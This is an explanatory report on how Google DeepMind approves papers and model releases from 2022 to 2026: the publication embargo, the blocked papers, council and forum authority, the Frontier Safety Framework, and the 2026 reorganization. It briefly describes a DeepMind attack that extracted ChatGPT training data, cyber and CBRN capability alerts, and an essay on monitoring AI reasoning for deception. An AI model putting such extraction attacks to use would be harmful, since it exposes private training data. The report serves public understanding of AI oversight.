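Google DeepMind released a later biology model, AlphaGenome, in much the same order. The model takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation would affect gene activity. Avsec and Latysheva (2025) announced it in *AlphaGenome* in June 2025 and offered it for non-commercial research through the company's servers. The paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, when the company also released the weights. By then, more than 3,000 scientists had used the hosted version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). The weights are also limited to non-commercial use, but Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* says requests are processed immediately, which leaves little room to vet applicants. The announcement, the paper's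 discussion section and the download page describe no biosecurity review and do not mention the council. A summary of a June 2025 news story in *Science* mentioned that DeepMind was "addressing biosecurity concerns", without details. A review may still have taken place, since the council's part in AlphaFold 3 is known from a separate company document. AlphaGenome was also trained only on human and mouse DNA, so reviewers may have had less to worry about than with a model of viruses.

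## Tighter rules on publishing papers, 2023–2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 paper but withheld the code. Several of its researchers said it also made some papers harder to publish during this period.

Hassabis gave an early hint of the change in TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). "We have to start thinking about the freeloaders," he said, meaning people who read published research but contribute none. He said these included nation states but declined to name them. TIME took this as a suggestion that the AI industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings openly.

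Hassabis may have made his remark about freeloaders before ChatGPT came out, which would mean he was considering publishing less before ChatGPT made the competition obvious. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalled interviewing him in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the article based on that interview appeared on 12 January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, and also discusses ChatGPT, so Hassabis may have given some of his answers later.

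Hassabis did not say whether he worried more about hostile governments, which suggests a safety reason for publishing less, or about rival companies, which suggests a commercial one.

### The debate over the Chinchilla paper

In the same article, Hassabis discussed Chinchilla, a paper DeepMind published in early 2022. The paper showed that developers were training many of the most advanced AI models inefficiently and explained how they could get more capable models from the same computing power. Hassabis said DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies might use it to release more powerful systems without firm safeguards.

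TIME identified the IRC as DeepMind's internal ethics board, so it was almost certainly the committee that endorsed the AlphaFold release. The Chinchilla account is better evidence about the review of papers, because the danger was in the findings themselves and the reviewers could not have dealt with it by labelling some predictions or blocking some server requests.

DeepMind published the paper anyway, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". This is a good reason if other laboratories were about to publish the same finding, but a weaker one if they were keeping it secret, because publishing it would then have revealed the finding to every company that had not yet worked it out.

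The ethical argument against publishing Chinchilla was very close to a commercial one, because a paper that helps careless companies build better models also helps careful competitors. Someone who wanted to protect DeepMind's lead could have made the same case to the committee. Hassabis mentioned only the ethical concern, and there is little reason to doubt him on this point, since DeepMind published the paper.

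TIME also reported that disagreements went to DeepMind's executive leaders for a final decision, according to Lila Ibrahim, who chaired the committee. DeepMind had left this out of its 2022 account of the IRC. The committee had representatives from all areas of the company. It had no veto in the sense used earlier, because the executives could overrule a refusal. It may still have had the power to approve papers, with executives deciding only disputed cases, or it may have only advised.

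Ibrahim was an executive, so she could have taken part in a dispute at both levels. When asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, she replied, "We haven't had that issue yet." Hassabis would not say whether the independent ethics board reportedly promised in 2014 existed, calling this "all confidential". He did say that DeepMind's ethics structure had "evolved" since Google bought the company. The Responsibility and Safety Council probably inherited the IRC's arrangement for settling disputes, though neither Hassabis nor Ibrahim was describing the council at the time.

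### Products before papers

Later in 2023, the Washington Post reported a more definite change at Google. According to Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*, a short summary of the Post's story, Google had usually published its discoveries before building products with them, but now planned to publish papers only after the discoveries were in products. The Post attributed the policy to Jeff Dean, who led Google Research and had blocked the language-model paper in 2020.

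Dean's policy had commercial grounds. It was about what competitors could learn from a paper, while the "sensitive topics" review was largely about how a paper might make Google look. In one famous case, a competitor had already benefited from Google's research. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and Márquez pointed out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the design became a fundamental part of OpenAI's models.

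Dean's authority covered Google Research, which included Brain until the merger. Feber mentioned Google and DeepMind together, but Dean did not run DeepMind, and it is unclear whether his policy still applied to Brain's researchers after they joined the new laboratory. Read strictly, the policy could also delay a paper indefinitely, because many discoveries never become products.

### The six-month embargo

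On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper cited seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead in AI.

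The most specific new rule was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Summaries of the newspaper's report differ slightly on how the rule worked. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* said the embargo lasted "up to six months" and applied only to some papers, while the company blocked others entirely. *Shifting Tides*, a longer summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, called it a "potential" embargo. Six months may therefore have been the maximum rather than the standard delay.

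Even a temporary delay can do lasting damage to a paper. A team that finishes a study of a new training method in January but cannot submit it until July may miss that year's main conference, and another laboratory may publish the same idea first. The team might then get little credit for its work. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", according to ITdaily, and some researchers gave this as their direct reason for leaving.

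Authors also had to win over more people. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, described a requirement for multiple approvals, while joshuaberkowitz.us wrote that researchers had to convince several stakeholders that a paper was worth publishing. If each approval is compulsory, one person can hold up a paper by refusing, whereas authors who only need enough support may be able to go ahead despite an objection.

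None of these summaries defines "strategic" or identifies who applied the label to a paper. That person would have had considerable power, much like whoever chose which papers went before the IRC. The label might have covered only the methods used to train the next version of Gemini, or it could have covered most of the laboratory's research on language models. One current researcher thought the company would be unlikely to release something like the Transformer paper under the new approach, which suggests that at least some staff understood the rule broadly.

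#### The company's defence

Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. According to the account on joshuaberkowitz.us, the company also argued that the changes helped researchers by telling them early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

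The argument about early warning is reasonable. Most researchers would rather learn that a project is secret before they start, when they can still choose another, than after a year of work. But the company would have to tell them what counts as strategic and keep to that definition. Making this argument also means conceding that some good research will not be published, so it is more a defence of how the company restricts papers than a denial that it does.

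"Hundreds of papers" is weak evidence that the rules are mild, because the figure does not show whether the total rose or fell, or how many papers authors had wanted to publish. A laboratory could also keep its total steady by publishing more on biology or robotics and less on language models, which is roughly what one would expect from an embargo on generative AI papers.

### A named researcher's account

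All these summaries are based on one newspaper report with unnamed sources, so their agreement adds little evidence. Nicholas Carlini's account is more valuable because he wrote it first-hand and under his own name. Carlini is the security researcher who complained in 2021 that Google's lawyers had rewritten his paper on language models and private data. He joined Google Brain in 2018 and explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind in a post dated 5 March 2025, almost four weeks before the Financial Times published its story.

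In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined. He held that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not be written like press releases or hedged like legal briefs. He believed DeepMind's leaders did not share these views. He excluded his colleagues and immediate managers from the criticism, saying they had supported him in every way possible.

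Carlini published many papers despite the restrictions he complained about. He said he had been able to write them only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". If so, a determined and well-known researcher could get past a formally strict approval process. A junior colleague with the same result might have given up, so counting published papers would miss this kind of restriction.

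There are reasons to be careful with his account. He was comparing 2025 with 2018, so some of the difficulty may date from Google's tighter reviews of 2020 rather than the merger. He was about to join Anthropic, a competitor, which he praised for treating safety research as something to publish. He kept the details of his internal complaints private, so outsiders cannot check any particular decision. He may also have been one of the former scientists who spoke to the Financial Times, in which case the two accounts are not fully independent. Still, he had little to gain from inventing the problem, and he acknowledged that Anthropic had given him special assurances that others might not receive.

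Carlini's case also suggests that the new rules may have protected more than trade secrets. Research on how attackers can break a model or extract private data from it seldom helps a competitor build a better one, but it can embarrass the company that owns the model.

### The two disputed papers

The Financial Times described two papers that Google DeepMind had reportedly blocked, one that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4 and another that revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT. Sherwood News also reported, in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, that the company had held back both kinds of work.

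The reported reason for blocking the first paper was commercial, since its results made a Google product look worse than a rival's. Three former scientists separately told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that exposed Gemini's weaknesses, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*. Their account makes the story of the blocked paper more believable but does not confirm it, because they described a general attitude. The paper's comparison of the two products may also have been poor. Companies sometimes have sound scientific reasons to stop a paper, as Dean said Google had in 2020, but the summaries contain no such defence of this decision.

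The decision to block the ChatGPT paper is harder to explain. A company that wanted only to damage its competitors would have published it. According to ITdaily, Google DeepMind blocked such papers because it did not want to appear "hostile". The usual commercial reasons do not quite apply, since the paper would not have helped OpenAI build better models or directly hurt Gemini. The company may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing Gemini's flaws, which would be a commercial reason, but this is a guess.

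In its reply, Google DeepMind suggested a different concern, that attackers could use the details of a security flaw before it was fixed. It said it followed a policy of responsible disclosure, which gives a company time to fix a flaw before researchers make it public. Typically, the researchers report the flaw privately, agree on or announce a deadline, and publish once the company has fixed the flaw or the deadline has passed.

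Responsible disclosure would explain a delay but not a permanent refusal, because most of the reason for secrecy would disappear once OpenAI fixed the flaw. The summaries do not give the date of the decision or describe the flaw, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind refused the paper outright or told its authors to wait. An author might sincerely describe a long wait as a block, especially if nobody said when it would end.

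The laboratory did not suppress all research of this kind. In late 2023, 404 Media reported on a paper in which DeepMind researchers got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data. They spent $200 and recovered more than 10,000 unique examples, totaling several megabytes of text. They estimated that a better-funded attacker could extract gigabytes. 404 Media tried the attack and got a refusal, which is consistent with OpenAI having already fixed the problem, although one failed attempt does not prove it.

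The published paper supports the company's claim that it releases work on security flaws, at least sometimes. It does not disprove the report that another paper was blocked, since the rules may have changed after 2023 or different managers may have judged the two papers differently.

### Who made the decisions

The table gives the reported ground for each decision and whoever the sources named as responsible.

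| Decision | Reported ground | Decision-maker named |
|---|---|---|
| To publish Chinchilla, 2022 | The reviewers considered a hazard, that careless companies might build stronger models | The IRC discussed it, but TIME does not make clear who took the final decision |
| To put products before papers, 2023 | Commercial | Jeff Dean, according to the Washington Post |
| To embargo "strategic" papers, by April 2025 | Commercial | DeepMind's management, according to ITdaily |
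| To block the paper comparing Gemini with GPT-4 | Commercial | No person or committee |
| To block the paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses | Avoiding an appearance of hostility | No person or committee |
| To make security papers harder to approve | Leaders did not believe such research should be open by default | "DeepMind leadership", according to Carlini |

Only the account of Chinchilla mentions a review committee. Neither Carlini nor any of the summaries of the Financial Times report cited here mentions the Responsibility and Safety Council, so these sources do not show that the council was responsible for the embargo.

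The reported purpose also makes it unlikely that the council created the embargo. The council reviews work against the AI Principles, which do not cover whether a paper would be useful to OpenAI. A fixed six-month delay also fits a commercial motive better than a safety one, because it ends whether or not anyone has developed a defence against the hazard.

The council may still have had a part in the new process. It could have been one of the groups that authors had to convince, and some of its members may belong to the "leadership" that Carlini criticized. But if a member supported the embargo as a manager, that would not make it the council's decision.

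The two kinds of review could apply to different parts of one paper. In the invented study of viral mutations, the council might worry about the table of measurements, while a manager concerned about competitors might care only about the training code. Even if the council were satisfied, the authors could still have to wait six months to publish.

Product leadership appears to have influenced the rules, but the evidence is indirect. The embargo was meant to protect generative AI, where Google was competing hardest, and the paper critical of Gemini threatened a particular product. ITdaily reported that teams working on commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams. Someone who knew the plans for Gemini would probably have to help decide whether a paper was strategic, because a research manager might not know which methods the next version would use. But no source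 identifies a product manager who approved or refused a paper. The laboratory's leaders seem to have adopted the rules for commercial reasons, and product staff may have helped apply them.

### What happened after April 2025

Nolan described the embargo again in August 2026 and did not mention any later change. Tom Hurd, founder of the data company Zeki, told her that Google DeepMind's trouble attracting and keeping staff had coincided with its tighter publication rules. According to Zeki, in the second quarter of 2023 the laboratory hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. A quarter of those who left in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis went to Anthropic.

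The timing fits Hurd's explanation, but much else changed in those years. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan about recent departures attributed them to large offers from rivals, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Publication rules may have contributed to the low morale. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Lifting the embargo would not have resolved that complaint, which was about more than papers.

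Some early predictions about the new rules were too pessimistic. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine Google DeepMind releasing projects as important as AlphaFold so readily under them. The laboratory later published and released AlphaGenome. The embargo reportedly covered strategic work on generative AI, so it may not have applied to a biology model. Her warning is more convincing for research on language models, where competitors could use a new method immediately.

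Other companies were also becoming more secretive. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described AI companies withholding research they might once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas that had helped the field grow. If competitors publish less, Google DeepMind loses more by publishing freely, which worsens the "freeloaders" problem Hassabis raised. Google DeepMind's own restrictions give competitors the same reason to publish less.

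The laboratory's safety researchers have continued to publish in some forms. In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. In one of them, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should preserve people's ability to read an AI system's reasoning, so that they can watch for deception. The essay is evidence that safety staff can argue publicly for a position, but it is less useful for judging how the company treats technical papers, because such an essay need not reveal how Google trains its models or report an embarrassing test result.

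Staff who think the company has blocked a paper unfairly may also be reluctant to complain publicly. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that many employees in London had signed agreements not to disparage the company, often as a condition of getting the job. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee said that even if a court would not enforce it, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google answered that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed the contracts of new ones, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026). The dispute was about public criticism of the company, not the approval of papers, but the clause may help explain why Carlini, who was leaving, gave his name while the scientists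 who spoke to the Financial Times did not.

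## Who approves model releases, 2023 to early 2026

In technical reports, model cards and a report to the OECD, Google has described who reviewed its Gemini models before release. Several of these documents name the council, and they are the best record of its authority over any kind of work. However, no public source names the person or committee that applied Google DeepMind's 2025 embargo to particular papers.

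Papers may not go through the same steps as model releases, so evidence about releases cannot establish what the council may do to a paper. Still, if the council could only advise on a model that millions of people would use, it would be surprising for it to have the authority to block a paper alone.

### Two assessments for the first Gemini models

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes two layers of review. The Responsible Development and Innovation team assessed each model, and the council reviewed that assessment. Google's company-wide AI Principles team separately assessed products that used the models, such as the chatbot Gemini Advanced, before they launched.

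The model assessments covered violent and sexual content, child safety, stereotyping, and whether someone could use the models for surveillance by having them describe images and video. The team also considered environmental and economic effects.

Google reported that the product review led staff to run extra safety tests on data similar to what businesses use, and to add protections such as safety filters, before offering the Ultra model to business customers. It did not report any change that the council asked for.

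Google wrote that the assessments and test results helped to "inform deployment decisions". After the reviews, staff prepared an internal model card for each "approved version" of a model, but Google did not say who approved these versions. The passage appears to come from a later revision of the report, so it may describe the process in early 2024 better than the one Google used for the first release in December 2023.

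### "Made" or "informs"

Google attributed more power to the council in 2025. That February, it wrote that "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" considered test results, safeguards and risks "before making a launch decision". Google did not name the executives in that passage.

Two months later, Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) that the council gave feedback on early assessments, reviewed the results of assurance evaluations, and "made release decisions". Google used the same phrase that year in the revised *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). It used weaker verbs in its report to the OECD and in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models.

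| Date in 2025 | Document | The council's part in releases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Gemini 2.0 Flash card | "made release decisions" |
| 22 April | Google's report to the OECD | "RSC decisions inform releases" |
| 9 May | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview card, revised | "made release decisions" |
| 26 June | Gemini 2.5 Flash card | "made release decisions" |
| July | Gemini 2.5 technical report | "informs release decisions" |
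| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card | "made release decisions" |

A change in procedure probably doesn't explain the different verbs, because the council would have had to lose and regain its power twice in under four months. The Gemini 2.5 Flash card refers readers to the technical report for more detail, although the two describe the council's role differently.

Saying that the council "made release decisions" suggests that a model needed its approval, while saying that it "informs" them suggests an advisory role. The phrase in the OECD report falls somewhere between the two. For example, the council might have decided whether a model was safe enough, leaving a senior manager to choose whether and when to launch it. If so, the model cards may describe a two-step process as a single step.

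It is also possible that the council's view normally settled the matter, but a more senior person could overrule it. Both verbs would then be defensible, because the council would decide most cases and only inform the decision when there was a dispute.

Google reused nearly the same sentence in all four cards, so they don't count as four separate confirmations. The report to the OECD probably deserves somewhat more weight on this point, because Google was answering an international organisation's direct questions about how it governs AI, and someone likely checked the answers closely. However, the cards concern named models and use the past tense, so they are claims about particular events.

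These documents suggest that the council had a formal role in releasing Gemini models in 2025, and that Google was willing to call that role decisive. That is a stronger description than the "recommendations" of 2023. But none of the documents describes the council refusing a release, or a release going ahead over its objections, so they do not show whether the council approved models or only advised on them.

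### What the council had to judge

According to the Gemini 2.5 technical report, a group outside the development team ran the assurance evaluations, and the council received the results as part of the release review.

The Gemini 2.5 models broke Google's content rules less often than earlier models in most kinds of test. They did worse when a question included an image, and slightly worse when users could see the model's reasoning. When shown photographs of people, they were more likely to make unsupported guesses about people with lighter skin than about those with darker skin.

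The trade-off was clearer with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google had trained to refuse fewer harmless requests. In automated tests, it broke the content rules more often than the previous Flash model. Google listed increases of 8.7% for text and 12.9% for images. Staff read the flagged replies and concluded that nearly all were false alarms or minor. The assurance evaluations also showed about the same level of safety as before.

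Releasing the model on that evidence seems reasonable, but it meant accepting a few more bad answers in return for a more helpful model. According to the card, the council made that decision. Google did not record what the council's members thought about the increases, or whether they discussed them.

The council had less discretion over child safety. Expert teams set "launch thresholds" that models had to meet, and Google reported that the Gemini 2.5 models met or improved on them. A fixed threshold makes an objection easier to defend, because a reviewer can point to a failed test instead of arguing about how much risk is acceptable. Google has not described a comparable threshold for papers.

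The hardest known release decision concerned Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that processes several possible answers in parallel. Google's evaluators found that it could provide enough information about some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios to trigger an early warning. They needed more time to determine whether it could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties.

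Google released the model on 1 August 2025 without waiting for the final assessment. It added measures to stop dangerous replies, monitored use for serious abuse, and arranged to limit or disable abusers' accounts. Testers tried to get around these protections. According to Google, an internal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, showed that the measures dealt with the identified risks.

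If the card's wording is literally true, the council allowed a release while a question about weapons of mass destruction remained open, which would be the most consequential decision publicly attributed to it. Its members may have insisted on the protections first, which would be good evidence that the council could attach conditions. But specialists in extreme risks may equally have designed the protections and written the safety case before the council saw anything. Google did not explain the order of events.

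### The Frontier Safety Framework

The early warning for Deep Think came from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. The company published the framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm if the company did nothing. A model reaches one of these levels if it makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level.

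When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing its models' hacking abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

The February 2025 version of the framework assigned approval of such plans to appropriate corporate governance bodies, and listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Trust & Safety Compliance Council at Google as examples. It also assigned the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework.

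This clause is unusually clear that a review body would approve something, not just comment on it. But because the three bodies were only examples, one of the others could approve a plan without the council. The clause also covered only response plans, which deal with models that may be approaching a dangerous ability. Most releases, like most papers, would never need one.

The Gemini 2.5 technical report describes the cyberattack plan without naming the body that approved it. The clause therefore shows that the council could have approved the plan, but not that it did.

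In November 2025, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under the September version of the framework, which had added a level for models that manipulate people. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical level, but it met the alert threshold for cyberattacks after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set. In a newer set of 13 challenges, it solved none from start to finish.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

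Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish information about its models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had run assurance evaluations before the release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The report had not appeared a week later.

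Google published the card on 16 April, just over three weeks after the release. The company promised to publish a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon, and a full technical report once the Gemini 2.5 models were generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager" and said its lateness was worrying. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

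By 9 May Google had added the results of its dangerous-capability tests, including the alert about cyberattacks. People had therefore been able to use the model for at least three weeks before the public could learn about the alert.

TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

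Google could probably have published a summary of its test results on 25 March if it already had them, as its spokesperson indicated. Its best defence is that it tested the model before releasing it and called the first version experimental, and many companies would save a full report for a finished product. But a short model card does not require a finished product, and the label "experimental" does not make a model less capable of helping someone attack a computer.

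The council may have done its work despite the delay. According to the revised card, it reviewed the evaluations and made release decisions for this model. None of Google's descriptions of the council makes it responsible for having a card ready before launch, so it could do everything expected of it and still leave outsiders unable to check the result.

Google was quicker to document its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published the model card and a separate report on the tests for severe risks in November 2025, the same month as the release.

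### The Launch Review forum

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contained more information about training data and permitted uses than earlier cards, but less about who had decided to release the model. It mentioned neither the council nor assurance evaluations. Instead, it stated that "Ethics & Safety Reviews" had taken place before the release. Specialist teams from outside the development team still tested the model through what Google called "human red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

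Gemini 3 Pro may not have been the first model with the new wording. Google DeepMind also issued or revised several Gemini cards in September and October 2025, according to *Model cards*, a dated list on its website.

The council still existed on 11 December 2025, when Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, on Google DeepMind's website, that it monitored emerging risks, reviewed ethics and safety assessments, and worked to "implement relevant technical and policy mitigations". The last of these was new, because the company had earlier said that the council recommended safeguards and developers put them in place. Isaac and Larter did not mention release decisions.

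Two months later, in February, Google wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its model launches go to a different body, "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". Applications that use the models go through separate reviews. The report does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council, even in its section on "Governance Forums".

"Approves" is clearer than "informs" and suggests that a model cannot be released without the forum's agreement, which would count as approving in the earlier table. Google did not say who sits on the forum, when it began, whether it had ever refused a release, or whether Hassabis or someone at Google could overrule it.

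The forum is unlikely to be the council under another name, because Google DeepMind's website still used the council's usual name in March 2026, as the December post had. It remains possible, since the council itself was probably DeepMind's old review committee renamed.

The forum may instead have taken over release decisions from the council in the second half of 2025. This fits the dates well, since Google credited the council with those decisions on 1 August, left it out of the Gemini 3 Pro card in November, and named the forum in February. The council would have kept its other work, which is roughly what Isaac and Larter described.

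A third possibility is that the two bodies had always worked together. The council would review the safety evidence and give its view, and the forum would weigh that view against other factors such as cost, quality and timing. This would explain why Google wrote in 2025 that the council's decisions "inform" releases. It would also mean the four model cards overstated the council's role.

The third explanation seems slightly more likely than the second. It accounts for the weaker verbs in the April and July 2025 cards, in which Google still credited the council with release decisions, and it does not assume an unannounced reorganization. But Google has not explained how the two bodies are related, and the evidence for either explanation is a few short phrases. Under both explanations, the council did not have final authority over model releases by February 2026.

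This affects the council's independence as well as its power. If the council reports to a forum that also considers commercial timing, its members can concentrate on safety and let the forum weigh the two. But the forum can more easily set aside a safety objection when it is one of several considerations and comes from people who don't make the decision. How well the arrangement works would depend on whether the forum must respond to the council's objections, which Google has not said.

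The change has no clear effect on papers. Google described the forum as reviewing model launches, and most papers do not involve one. The same report's passage on research is about studying the risks of AI and does not cover who approves manuscripts. The forum could still affect when some papers are published, since a technical report on a new Gemini model would normally have to wait until the forum had approved the model.

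### The AGI Futures Council

In the same report, Google described an AGI Futures Council, made up of members of its senior management and Alphabet's board. The council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on AGI's long-term opportunities, risks and effects. Its topics include sharing the benefits widely, priorities for safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and agreement on national and international standards.

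Google's report mentions the AGI Futures Council but not Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council, which has a similar name. No source shows that one replaced the other, and in March 2026 Google DeepMind's website still described Legg's council as working with the Responsibility and Safety Council.

The AGI Safety Council helps to evaluate particular research and projects inside the laboratory, while the AGI Futures Council considers long-term questions for the whole company. A researcher worried about a dangerous training method would have an obvious reason to consult the Safety Council, but the concern would probably reach the Futures Council only if senior managers took it there.

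The AGI Futures Council has better access to power than any other body in this account. Its members include Alphabet directors, who can question Google's executives and Hassabis in a way that a committee of the laboratory's own staff cannot. But Google described the council as making recommendations and gave it no stated role in approving models, projects or papers.

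## The 2026 reorganization and the move of the responsibility team

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind. He became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai. Later that month, news broke that Google would move the laboratory's responsibility team into the division that handles its lobbying.

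Kavukcuoglu's promotion affects who would settle a dispute over a paper, and the responsibility team's transfer appears to put one of the council's co-chairs outside the laboratory whose work she reviews. Google did not present either change as a reform of the council.

### Research and products under Kavukcuoglu

Pichai and Hassabis explained the new leadership to staff in separate messages in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research", and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers. The app had more than 950 million monthly users, so a paper about Gemini's faults now concerns a product that the head of the laboratory is expected to make successful.

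Suppose a team finds that Gemini gives worse medical advice than a competitor's model and wants to publish the comparison. The laboratory's most senior manager is responsible for both the research and the app. If he refused to allow publication, the team could appeal only to Pichai, who runs all of Google.

The reorganization is less of a break than it looks. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while", and neither he nor Pichai described the app as new to the laboratory. Zhao (赵), in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, reports that Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said Kavukcuoglu had in practice been running the laboratory's research for a long time and the announcement only made this formal. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Zhao described the aim as removing the barrier between research and products so that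 Google could bring AI products to market faster.

Google had reason to hurry. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and several top researchers, including Gemini's co-lead, had left for competing laboratories, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Other employees said publicly that they resigned over an April agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's technology. A laboratory behind its rivals has more to lose by publishing a useful training method, so the new leadership had little commercial reason to relax the embargo on "strategic" papers.

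Kavukcuoglu may still be sympathetic to authors. Pichai credited him with leading the way on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. DeepMind published papers on both. He was also the first author of DeepMind's 2022 account of the IRC, so he knows how the earlier committee worked.

Hassabis apparently no longer controls the laboratory, but he will advise "across models and research", according to Pichai. Staff in London wondered whether he would have any real influence, and one engineer told Fortune (2026) that some colleagues thought Hassabis might eventually leave the company. If the laboratory's executives settle the council's disagreements, as they settled the IRC's, Kavukcuoglu rather than Hassabis probably now has the final say on a disputed paper, unless Pichai steps in.

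The change also gives the laboratory and Isomorphic separate heads. Hassabis ran both during the dispute over AlphaFold 3. In a similar case today, Kavukcuoglu, who does not run Isomorphic, could argue for releasing the code. The separation is incomplete because Hassabis still chairs the laboratory.

Jeff Dean announced on the same day that he was leaving to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, his longtime Google colleague. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected. Dean had reportedly introduced Google's policy of putting products before papers. He told The New York Times that his new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean was talking about the freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, not about publication, but his remark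 suggests that he found a public company constraining.

In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis did not mention the council, its co-chairs or the rules for publishing research.

### The transfer to global affairs

Erin Woo reported the responsibility team's transfer in the Wall Street Journal in late August. About 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and discussions on a company message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES gave the date as early September and described the transfer as part of a wider reorganization.

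The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Such tests produced the early warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025, although Google did not name the people who ran them. The team also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

Some members feared that the move would make their research less independent. They also worried that they would no longer know what the Gemini developers were doing, which could keep them from asking the right research questions. For example, if developers planned to let a chatbot remember months of private conversations, a researcher studying emotional dependence would want to know before designing her study. If she learned of the feature only at its launch, her results might describe a product that people no longer used.

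Staff took these objections to their managers, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). Some disliked the plan enough to ask to join research groups that were staying in the laboratory, but Google refused. The refusals are not evidence that Google wanted to punish anyone, because a company that is moving a team usually wants to keep it together.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety work. It said that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This response does not address the fear that a division responsible for lobbying might influence what the researchers study or publish, though it is a reasonable answer to a complaint about poor coordination.

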